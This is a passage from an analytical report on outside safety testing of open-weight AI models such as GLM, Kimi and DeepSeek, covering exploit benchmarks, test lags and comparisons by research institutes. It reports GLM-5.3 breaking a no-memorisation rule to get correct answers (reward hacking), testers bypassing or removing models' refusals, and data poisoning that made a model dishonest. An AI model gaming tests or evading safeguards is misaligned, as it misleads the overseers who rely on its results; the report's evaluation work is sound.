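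This kind of memory doesn't help an attacker find new flaws, because nobody has a clean copy of a program whose flaw is still undiscovered. Tests with planted flaws may therefore exaggerate how dangerous a model is. Z.ai offered some evidence that GLM-5.3 can find real flaws. Its public ledger listed 2,436 of them in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That was the developer's own count, and Z.ai has since taken the ledger down.

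Irregular then forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular classed this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by breaking a condition that the tester cares about. The result is some outside evidence of how a leading Chinese model behaves, as opposed to what it can do. The violation is minor, and a model that ignores a rule about copying might still obey one about staying inside a test environment. But the rule was explicit, and a tester who checked only the answers would have marked these runs as successes.

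Testers can avoid the memory problem by using flaws that have never been public. Dual Use, a security research group, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on ten scenarios with vulnerabilities the group had found itself, including one that let it take over accounts at a major American bank. The model had to find and exploit each flaw without help, with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. The group reports in *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* that GLM-5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, whose outputs Z.ai had allegedly used to train it.

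That result is better than CAISI's for GLM-5.2, a later model from the same company, which CAISI judged to be about level with Opus 4.6 in cyber. Ten scenarios discovered by one group are a narrow sample, and web applications may suit the GLM models. But the flaws were private, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. The test also meets the threshold for a hazard task, and Dual Use published it within weeks of GLM-5.1's release.

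### Anthropic's test of a competitor

Anthropic published its test of GLM-5.3 in September 2026, three to seven weeks after Z.ai announced the model on August 14. Z.ai did not release the weights at first, so Anthropic could have had them for about a month at most before publishing.

GLM-5.3 produced 50 full exploits in 410 attempts, and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview produced 56. If Mythos Preview had the same number of attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. The difference of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than the standard error of about 2.3 points, so the test does not show which model is better at producing full exploits.

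The true uncertainty may be larger, because the 410 attempts are consistent with ten tries at each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, and repeated tries at one flaw are not independent. If the test was designed this way, GLM-5.3 could have reached 50 successes by exploiting just five flaws on every try. Such a model would be much less useful to an attacker than one that occasionally succeeded against all 41.

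Even so, 50 exploits is a large change from July, when neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 managed a full exploit on any of those flaws in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. A likely reason, according to Axios, is that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments. If a few months of such practice can improve a GLM model this much, other people might be able to improve Kimi K3 in the same way, using its public weights.

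Anthropic also bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. A version of the model that Anthropic modified to suppress refusals kept most of its ordinary abilities, as Kumari reported, so an attacker would lose little by making the same change. This part of the work reaches the fourth step of the depth scale, which the tests by METR, SaferAI and Irregular did not. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by also training it to be more capable in biology and hacking. Anthropic's published figures cover cyber and safeguards, so they don't show how much GLM-5.3 could help with a biological weapon.

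Anthropic sells closed models, and a free model that is nearly as good threatens that business. Evidence that GLM-5.3 is dangerous could also persuade governments to restrict it. The Next Web notes that Anthropic used to complain mainly about the theft of intellectual property and now names safety as its chief worry about open weights. These are good reasons to look for confirmation elsewhere, though they don't make the test wrong.

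Z.ai's own figures are only weak evidence for Anthropic's estimate. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. But Z.ai wants customers to think that its model is powerful, and Anthropic has reasons to want governments to think so too.

The tests by NIST and Irregular are better checks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, a little over four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so Anthropic's result agrees closely with NIST's four-month estimate. Irregular also found GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model it had tested. But GLM-5.3 failed ten of Irregular's 13 scenarios every time, so being level with Mythos Preview at building exploits does not mean it can carry out complete attacks as well.

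Anthropic's choice of comparison also makes GLM-5.3 look closer to the frontier than it was, because Anthropic had already released a stronger model, Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 in Z.ai's own figures. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, and in a six-hour test on ExploitGym, another set of attack-building tasks, it completed 247 tasks while GLM-5.3 completed 130.

Anthropic's finding on safeguards has less independent support than its finding on ability. Irregular saw no refusals from GLM-5.3, which is consistent with weak safeguards, but it did not try to bypass them. The exact bypass rate hardly matters for the downloaded model because, as NIST noted in July, people who host a model themselves can circumvent even robust safeguards. The rate matters more for Z.ai's own service, which most amateurs would probably try first.

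### Tests within days of release

Security companies often publish results faster than any of these organisations. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and Cisco published a test of it 11 days later. Cisco took 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, altered them to get past refusals, and sent them to R1, which refused none. Other security companies ran similar tests in the following weeks and also found R1's refusals weak.

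These tests were useful to a company that wanted to put R1 in a customer chatbot, but they reach only the first step of the depth scale, refusal prompts. METR's report, five weeks after Cisco's, covered what R1 could actually do. R1 would attempt almost anything, but it had trouble with computer tasks that take an expert more than half an hour, so it was less dangerous than Cisco's 100% suggests. A capable model that usually refuses could look safe in the same tests and still be dangerous once someone removes its refusals.

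Semgrep and Graphistry published tests of GLM-5.2 within about nine days of its release. The tests measured ability, so they were better guides to hazard than refusal counts, but the press read far too much into them. SecureWorld's *Alert* said that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, citing Semgrep and a Wall Street Journal report. A month later, CAISI found that Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Both results can be true, because noticing a missing permission check in source code is much easier than turning a memory error into a working attack.

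Semgrep's F1 score of 39% is also hard to translate into danger. F1 combines precision P, the share of reported flaws that are real, with recall R, the share of real flaws that the model reports:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that reports a quarter of the real flaws and is right 90% of the time scores 39%, the same as one that reports 90% of the flaws and is right a quarter of the time. An attacker with plenty of time to check false alarms would much prefer the second model, while a busy security team might prefer the first. Semgrep sells tools to security teams, and its test suits a team choosing a model to review code, whose requirements differ from those of an attacker working alone. eWeek likewise judged that GLM-5.2's value would depend on how well it fits into work that people supervise.

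Graphistry's capture-the-flag test came closer to a hazard task, since GLM-5.2 had to complete the challenges. The model scored 28 out of 59, which is hard to interpret without knowing how older models and human experts did on the same challenges. The test also didn't cover biology, long attacks or what the model could do after further training.

| Tester | Model | Time from release to publication | Hazards | Depth step |
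|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | GLM-5.2 | About 9 days or less | Cyber (finding flaws only) | Below 3 |
| Graphistry | GLM-5.2 | About 9 days or less | Cyber | Probably 3 |
| Cisco | DeepSeek R1 | 11 days | Refusals only | 1 |
| METR | Kimi K2 Thinking | 13 days | Autonomous ability | 3 |
| METR | DeepSeek R1 | 44 days | Autonomous ability, AI research | 3 |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | 3 to 7 weeks | Cyber, safeguards | 3, partly 4 |
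| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | 7 to 11 weeks | Cyber, biology | 3 in cyber, 2 or 3 in biology |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | 7 to 11 weeks | Cyber, rule-breaking | 3 |

The lags for GLM-5.3 run from the announcement on August 14, and those for GLM-5.2 from the release of the weights.

METR's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking shows that a test can be both fast and reasonably deep. METR had already spent years writing private tasks, timing people on them and scoring earlier models, so testing a new model required only a host, some tuning and about a thousand runs. A tester that starts writing tasks on release day can count refusals within a week, but it can't hire experts and time them on eight-hour jobs in that time. A biology tester would need to do even more of the work before knowing which model it would test, because experts have to write the questions and other experts have to answer them for comparison.

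## Comparisons of many models by research institutes

Experts can take months to write a set of hazard tasks, but testers can then run it on any number of models. Several research institutes have given the same tests to ten or more models at a time. Readers can compare a Tencent model with an OpenAI one without wondering whether different tools or budgets explain the result. METR spent days adapting its set-up to DeepSeek R1, but nobody does this for each model in these large comparisons. The results can also be late, because those for the first model tested are held back until testers have finished with the last.

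Comparisons are especially useful for Chinese models because their developers publish so few safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies by mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch day. Even a test for toxic language or privacy counted. No major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests across cyber, biology and loss of control for a leading text model.

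### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's first comparison

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, ran one of the broadest comparisons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) tested 18 models that were available by July 10, 2025. Thirteen had open weights: six Qwen models from Alibaba, four Llama models from Meta, two from DeepSeek and one from Mistral. The other five were closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

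The laboratory chose its 18 models for variety in size, openness and design, so it left out some of the leading ones. The largest Qwen 3 model it tested had 32 billion parameters, although Alibaba had already released one with 235 billion. The closed models it tested included OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but not the stronger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reassuring result for these 18 models therefore doesn't extend to the most capable models of the time.

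The tests covered seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. The laboratory set thresholds using a framework it had written with Concordia AI. Under the framework, a red line marks an outcome that society should not tolerate, and a yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could lead to one. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, suitable for routine release with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

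The laboratory defines each scenario by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the ability that would make the harm possible. In a biological attack, for example, a hostile group might run an unfiltered copy of the model on a private computer and rely on the model's skill at fixing failed experiments. The same test score could therefore put a model in different zones, depending on the setting.

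None of the 18 models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Most of the 18 models were in the yellow zone for persuasion.

The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It tested whether they could find errors in laboratory protocols, what they knew about hazardous biology and chemistry, and whether they refused improper requests. It said it needed to study in more detail how an attack might happen before it could claim more. The result does not establish that the models are dangerous, but it is more than CAISI or UK AISI has published about any named Chinese model's biological ability.

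Some of the general-ability scores raise doubts about the set-up. DeepSeek's R1-0528, which reasons at length before answering, scored 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, the same as DeepSeek's older V3-0324. Yet R1-0528 did much better on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, scoring 86.7% to V3-0324's 53.3%. The tie may be a coincidence, or the default settings, which the laboratory used for every model, may have lowered R1-0528's GPQA score. To avoid this problem with GLM-5.2, CAISI first reproduced scores that the developer had published.

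### Simulated attacks in the February 2026 edition

The laboratory published its second edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), on February 15, 2026. It covered 13 models, including eight Chinese models from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. This appears to be the latest edition, and in April the project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed it as current.

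The main cyber test, PACEbench, has 32 simulated environments built around publicly catalogued flaws. Seventeen have a single vulnerable machine. Seven have several machines, some of which may be secure, so the model may have to work out which ones to attack. In five, the model must take over one machine to reach the next. In the last three, a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests, protects the target.

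Each model worked alone with standard hacking tools and had five attempts at each environment. It could take up to 80 steps against a single machine and 150 elsewhere. The overall score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D

A, B, C and D are the average scores for single machines, mixed networks, chains and defended targets. For GPT-5.2, this gives 0.082 + 0.111 + 0.020 + 0.067 = 0.280.

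| Model | Single machine | Mixed network | Chain | Defended | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
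| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 (September) | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

GLM-4.7 was the best open-weight model, with half the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It did as well as GPT-5.2 against single machines but worse on mixed networks. No model finished any of the five chains. Completing one would have earned at least 0.2, and the highest score was 0.133. UK AISI and Irregular found the same pattern in GLM-5.2 a few months later.

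Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their table gives three models a score of 0.333, or one success in three. The table is probably right, because the overall scores include those points and some of the text seems to come from an older version. For example, the description of how the laboratory chose its models still mentions DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, none of which is in the list of 13. Removing the points would not change the ranking, but it would cut MiniMax-M2.1's score from 0.153 to about 0.086. It would also change the conclusion about whether any model can get past such firewalls, which matters to defenders because companies rely on them.

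Grok-4's result shows the risk of using one set-up for every model. Grok-4 beat one of the 17 single machines, while ByteDance's much smaller Seed-OSS-36B beat five. Grok-4 was xAI's flagship when it came out in July 2025, so refusals or a poor fit with the agent program seem likelier explanations than a lack of ability. A tester working on Grok-4 alone would probably have investigated the low score.

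Liu and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are consistently more dangerous in automated attacks. The evidence for this is weak because they classed Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 as standard models, though both reason before answering.

Three of the 13 models, including Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, have no PACEbench score, so a listed model was not necessarily tested for every hazard. The laboratory updated its tests of persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but did not repeat its biology and chemistry tests for any of the 13. In one deception experiment, mixing only 1 to 5% of bad examples into the training data made a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. A careless user could cause such a change in an open-weight model by accident.

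The delays varied widely. The Kimi model dated from September 5, 2025, and had been out for 23 weeks when the results appeared. By then Moonshot had replaced it with K2 Thinking, which CAISI had already assessed. For ByteDance's Doubao model, dated December 28, the delay was only seven weeks. The laboratory published its comparison covering R1-0528 in July 2025, about two months before CAISI published its own results for that model.

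### Whether the laboratory is an outsider

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's comparisons count as outside assessments because it did not develop any of the models it tested. But it competes with the developers of those models, as Anthropic did when it tested GLM-5.3. The laboratory develops its own open-weight models, the Intern family, and included none of them in either edition.

China launched a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* as a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test models itself. That left testing to individual institutes, and those with state backing may find it hard to publish an alarming result about a company that the government wants to succeed.

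The scores show no obvious favouritism. A low cyber score makes a Chinese model look safer but also less capable, so it isn't clear which result a biased tester would want. CAISI, which used different tasks and faced different political pressures, also found leading American models ahead of Chinese ones. Bias in the choice of models is harder to check. The first edition included two models from DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, and the second included none.

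### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia AI repeats its comparison regularly. It introduced a monitoring platform in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, alongside a report for the third quarter of 2025. The platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four risk areas: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

Concordia AI gives each model a capability score and a safety score. A model is on the "Risk Pareto Frontier" if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model X scores 80 for capability and 40 for safety, Y scores 70 and 60, and Z scores 60 and 30. Y is not on the frontier, because X is more capable and less safe. Z is on it, because neither X nor Y is less safe. Most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which were far more capable than other models but about as safe.

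The platform also gives each model a risk index. In the year before the first report, the highest index recorded for any model rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. The highest index to date can never fall, so these increases don't mean that the average model became more dangerous. Indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then declined in cyber offence, biology and chemistry. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout.

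Since GPT and Claude models are among the most capable, their low indices must mostly reflect strong safeguards. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so the capability score is a better guide than the index for downloaded models. Removing model Y's refusals might cut its safety score from 60 to nearly zero, which would put it on the frontier without any change in ability. A falling index for DeepSeek or Qwen could simply reflect better refusals.

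Concordia AI's capability results come from public benchmarks, several of them academic. In biology, four models did better than human experts on BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find errors in a laboratory protocol. On LAB-Bench, two models beat experts at planning a cloning experiment, but the best model scored 71.5 on questions about DNA and protein sequences, against 79 for the experts. The high scorers that the announcement names on these tests were American closed models, so it doesn't establish that any Chinese open-weight model reached expert level.

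The refusal results are worse. SOSBench is a set of harmful science requests. Only 15% of models refused more than four-fifths of its biology requests, and 35% refused fewer than a fifth. For chemistry, 30% of models refused more than four-fifths.

### Whether public benchmarks are deep enough

Repeated public benchmarks can reach the depth of a hazard task, but not for every hazard. BioLP-Bench qualifies because it resembles the faulty-protocol test that OpenAI used on gpt-oss, and Cybench qualifies because the model has to carry out attacks. For chemistry, Concordia AI reported results on WMDP-Chem, which tests knowledge relevant to chemical weapons and reaches only the second step of the depth scale. For loss of control, Concordia AI highlighted MASK, a test of honesty. A dishonest model may mislead its operators, but MASK doesn't measure whether a model could act dangerously on its own.

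Even with suitable tasks, a broad comparison may greatly understate a model's ability. The highest Cybench score in Concordia AI's first report was 40.0, although GPT-5 was on its platform. CAISI had measured 73.5% for GPT-5 and 49.5% even for gpt-oss. The two organizations may have used different subsets of the challenges or different limits on time and attempts. Either way, Concordia AI's figure would be a poor basis for judging what a capable attacker could do.

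Training on public test questions can raise a model's scores. A comparison of many models is therefore better evidence for large differences in rank than for how dangerous any one model is. It is also useful for tracking trends if the tests stay the same.

On May 29, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the report for the first quarter of 2026, which found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI released version 2.0 of its platform on July 19. On August 12, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of that rise could come from the new version of the platform rather than the models, so it isn't directly comparable to the increases of 17 to 50% in the platform's first report.

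A regular schedule also causes delay. Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026 came out 59 days after the quarter ended. If it covered every model released in the quarter, the delay ranged from about eight weeks for models released on the last day to about 21 weeks for those released on the first. The average would be about 15 weeks, even if Concordia AI never fell behind. Models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 led the open-weight field for much less than 15 weeks.

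Concordia AI has also done paid work for DeepSeek and written a joint framework with Z.ai, two of the companies it monitors. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai. The first monitoring report came out before the paid work and the framework, and it rated American models safest, so there is little reason to suspect it of favouring Chinese developers. Later editions deserve more caution, because Concordia AI is now scoring a client and a co-author against their competitors.

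### Comparisons that measured other qualities

ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. In July 2025, CAICT rated 15 models, placing one in the "controllable" risk class, three in low, nine in medium and two in high. The tests appear to have concerned the safety of models that write code rather than catastrophic hazards, so a "high risk" label doesn't mean that a model could carry out a serious attack. Nine of the models were Qwen models, four were GLM models and two came from DeepSeek, so no other Chinese developers were covered.

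Government institutes have also tested models together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members come from several countries and the European Union. For the network's first meeting, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, instead of the usual comparison of several models by one tester. They measured its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented details missing from a text it had been given. None of these is a hazardous capability, so the exercise doesn't count toward coverage of catastrophic risk.

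A later joint exercise, in July 2025, did include cyber tasks for AI agents. The institutes wanted to learn how choices in testing change the results, not to judge how dangerous particular models were. This should make future assessments easier to compare. The cyber, biology and chemistry tests of Llama 3.1 405B came instead from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, about a year after Meta released the model.

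### Releases and hazards that other reports leave out

The published assessments by CAISI, UK AISI, METR, SaferAI and Irregular concentrate on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM models. The Shanghai comparison adds cyber tests of models from MiniMax and ByteDance. For developers like these two, a shallow test may be the only outside evidence available. The comparison's coverage of GLM-4.7 is also useful because Z.ai released that model only months before GLM-5.2, which several outside groups tested closely.

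Comparisons also cover hazards that the government reports on named Chinese models omit:

| Comparison | Cyber | Biology | Chemistry | Autonomy and deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Hazard tasks | Protocol errors, knowledge, refusals | Knowledge, refusals | Deception, AI research, self-replication |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026 | Hazard tasks | Not repeated | Not repeated | Deception, AI research, self-replication |
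| Concordia AI, third quarter of 2025 | Hazard tasks, knowledge | Protocol errors, cloning, refusals | Knowledge, refusals | Honesty |

The comparisons add the most in chemistry, where CAISI and UK AISI have published no results for a named Chinese model. SaferAI's 2026 test of GLM-5.2 covered biology but not chemistry. But the comparisons tested only models' knowledge of dangerous chemicals and whether they refuse to discuss them, not whether a model could help with the practical work of making a weapon.

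## Which releases were tested, how late, and which were not

Of 28 main open-weight releases from July 2024 to November 2026, at least 13 received a serious outside assessment, meaning one that included hazard tasks. The first such assessment was typically published five to six weeks after the release. Eleven of the 13 were tested on hazard tasks in cyber, only two or three in biology, and none in chemistry.

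The list includes each release that was its developer's main open-weight text model when it came out and had a new name or version number. The developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, plus the three borderline cases, Meta, Mistral and xAI. The list starts with Llama 3.1 405B because earlier open-weight models were much further behind the leading closed models. It leaves out dated revisions such as DeepSeek's R1-0528. There are many of these, and the best-known ones tend to be those that somebody tested, so adding only the best-known ones would overstate the share of releases that were tested.

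The list still has nothing from Xiaomi or Tencent, none of Alibaba's 2026 releases and only some of MiniMax's. Tested models are also more likely to be on it, because testing makes a model better known. A full list would probably have a lower share of releases with an established assessment.

### The releases

Lags run from the day the developer first offered the model to the public. "Autonomy" is short for autonomous action.

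| Release | First offered | Weights | First serious outside assessment | Hazards | Lag in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Same day | Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Cyber, biology | About 52 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Same day | Not established | | |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | Not established | | |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | Same day | Not established | | |
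| DeepSeek V3 | December 26, 2024 | Same day | METR, February 12, 2025 | Autonomy | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | Same day | METR, March 5, 2025 | Autonomy | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Same day | Not established | | |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | Same day | Not established | | |
| Kimi K2 | July 11, 2025 | Same day | OpenAI, August 5, 2025 | Biology | 3.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Same day | Not established | | |
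| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 21, 2025 | Same day | CAISI, September 30, 2025 | Cyber | 5.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | Same day | Not established | | |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | Same day | Not established | | |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | Same day | METR, November 19, 2025 | Autonomy | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | Same day | Not established | | |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Same day | Not established | | |
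| GLM-4.7 | December 22, 2025 | Same day | Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 15, 2026 | Cyber | 7.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | December 23, 2025 | Same day | Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 15, 2026 | Cyber | 7.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Same day | Not established | | |
| GLM-5 | February 11, 2026 | Same day | Not established | | |
| GLM-5.1 | By June 2026 | By June 2026 | Dual Use, 2026 | Cyber | A few |
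| Kimi K2.6 | By June 2026 | By June 2026 | Not established | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | April 2026 | CAISI, May 1, 2026 | Cyber | 4.3 or less |
| MiniMax-M3 | By June 2026 | By June 2026 | Not established | | |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | Same day | Graphistry, late June 2026 | Cyber | About 1.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 23, 2026 | Cyber | 1.0 |
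| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | About August 28, 2026 | CAISI, September 17, 2026 | Cyber | 4.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Autumn 2026 | November 5, 2026 | Not established | | |

The date for GLM-5 comes from Kerkhoff, in *GLM-5*.

"Not established" means that no published assessment by CAISI, UK AISI, METR, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, SaferAI, Irregular or Anthropic clearly shows that the release was tested on hazard tasks. The release may still have been tested, and there are good reasons to think that several were. CAISI used results from 35 models to estimate how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed, but its table of scores names only four. UK AISI tested open-weight models in 2025 without naming them. METR's June 2025 report covered Qwen models, which may include one or both of the Qwen models on the list.

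Concordia AI's quarterly reports could fill even more of the gaps, because its monitoring platform includes hazard tasks in cyber and biology. If the reports covered most of the releases marked "not established", testing of the Chinese developers' releases in those two areas would be nearly complete, although with weak elicitation. Thirteen is therefore a minimum, and the true number could be much higher.

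### Who reported first

For some releases, another body reported before a government institute did. The next table gives both lags in days for these releases. It includes R1-0528, which is not on the main list, because CAISI tested it alongside R1 and V3.1.

| Release | Government lag | Earlier outside assessment | What the government tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 253 | METR, 44 | 19 benchmarks, in one report on three models |
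| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 125 | METR, probably 30 | Same report |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40 | Not established | Same report |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 | METR, 13 | Eight benchmarks and a censorship test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 or less | Not established | Nine benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | 31 | Graphistry, about 9 | 15 benchmarks, refusals and hijacking |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | Not established | One benchmark and one simulated attack |
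| GLM-5.3 | 34 | Not established | Cyber |

METR's 30-day lag for R1-0528 is marked "probably" because METR described its subject as DeepSeek's mid-2025 models, and R1-0528 was DeepSeek's main release of that period. V4 Pro's lag is an upper limit because CAISI tested the model in April and published on May 1, which makes the lag at most 30 days if DeepSeek released the model in April.

The public got evidence about R1 much sooner than the government lag suggests. METR measured the model's autonomous ability within 44 days. Defenders who wanted scores on cyber benchmarks had to wait another 209 days for CAISI, though some of METR's tasks involved cyberattacks. Reports of a lag should therefore include which hazard was tested as well as who tested it.

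Private testers also tested GLM-5.2 before either government did, and ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reported some of their claims two weeks after the release. Graphistry's capture-the-flag test probably counts as a hazard task. If it doesn't, the delay for GLM-5.2 is CAISI's 31 days.

The testers published in a different order for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's report on the model, gives September 17 as the date CAISI published. Anthropic's report came out 12 days later, 46 days (6.6 weeks) after the launch. Irregular followed in October. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government agency for information technology, published on October 30, 77 days after the launch.

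In earlier work, the Japanese institute reported on October 2 that advanced exploit-building ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this on a test of GLM-5.2, which had been released 108 days before. By the time the report came out, GLM-5.3 had been available to download for about five weeks, and CAISI had already published its results on it. The lag meant that the finding, though accurate for GLM-5.2, was out of date as a description of what an attacker could download.

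### Coverage by depth and by hazard

These are the minimum numbers of releases, out of 28, with an established assessment at the third and fourth steps of the depth scale.

| Hazard | Hazard tasks | Worst-case tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 11 | 1 |
| Biology | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous action | 3 to 6 | 0 |
| Any of these | 13 | 1 |

The one worst-case test is Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3, in which it removed the model's refusals.

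Two releases definitely had outside biology testing. They are Llama 3.1 405B, tested by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Kimi K2, which OpenAI ran as a comparison when it tested gpt-oss. GLM-5.2 may be a third, but the depth of SaferAI's biology tasks is unclear. Counting K2 means accepting a competitor's comparison from a document about another model. OpenAI had no obvious reason to understate K2's capabilities, though showing that existing open models were capable would have helped its case for releasing gpt-oss. The result seems good enough to count, but searching by title for a biology assessment of K2 would not turn it up.

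In chemistry, the Shanghai laboratory tested Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge and refusals, which cover only the first two steps. In autonomous action, the three definite entries are DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, all tested by METR. Llama 3.1 405B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 are possible entries because they appear in the Shanghai laboratory's comparisons, which include self-replication and AI research, but the laboratory did not run every test on every model it listed.

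No Chinese release on the main list has an established hazard-task assessment in all three of cyber, biology and autonomous action. R1-0528, a revision that the list leaves out, does if METR's report covered it. SecureBio and OpenAI compared it with gpt-oss in biology, the Shanghai laboratory ran all its main tests on the model, and CAISI tested its cyber ability. This makes R1-0528 one of the best-covered Chinese models, through work by at least four organisations over about four months.

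Tests by rival developers could also cover models that institutes have not reported on. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports Z.ai's own tests of two competitors' models on the 869 tasks of ExploitGym. In six hours, Kimi K3 completed 70 tasks and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max completed 26, compared with 130 for GLM-5.3. The Qwen3.8-Max result may be the only public measurement of that model's exploit-building by anyone outside Alibaba.

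Z.ai wanted its own model to look good, however, so it had an incentive to spend less effort on the others. It also adjusted each model's time limit for its usual speed, so the comparison depends on those speed estimates. The card lists 32.2% for K3 on ExploitBench, close to the 32% that UK AISI and CAISI had measured. This supports the ExploitBench figure but doesn't verify the ExploitGym results. Qwen3.8-Max is not on the main list, so counting this test would not change the totals.

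### How long the releases waited

Twelve of the 13 assessed releases have dates precise enough to rank by lag. Their median lag is between the two middle values, 34 days for GLM-5.3 and 40 days for V3.1. The thirteenth is GLM-5.1, for which Dual Use published its test within weeks of the release. Including GLM-5.1 would keep the median between 34 and 40 days, whatever its exact lag.

That figure covers only releases with an established assessment. If the other 15 really had none by the end of November 2026, the Kaplan-Meier estimate would be that about 56% of releases were still waiting for an assessment after eight weeks and about 50% after a year. The median wait would be roughly a year, or there would be no median, depending on a single late test, the Shanghai laboratory's assessment of Llama 3.1 405B, and on whether two releases from early December 2025 still count as under observation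 at the point on the curve where that test falls.

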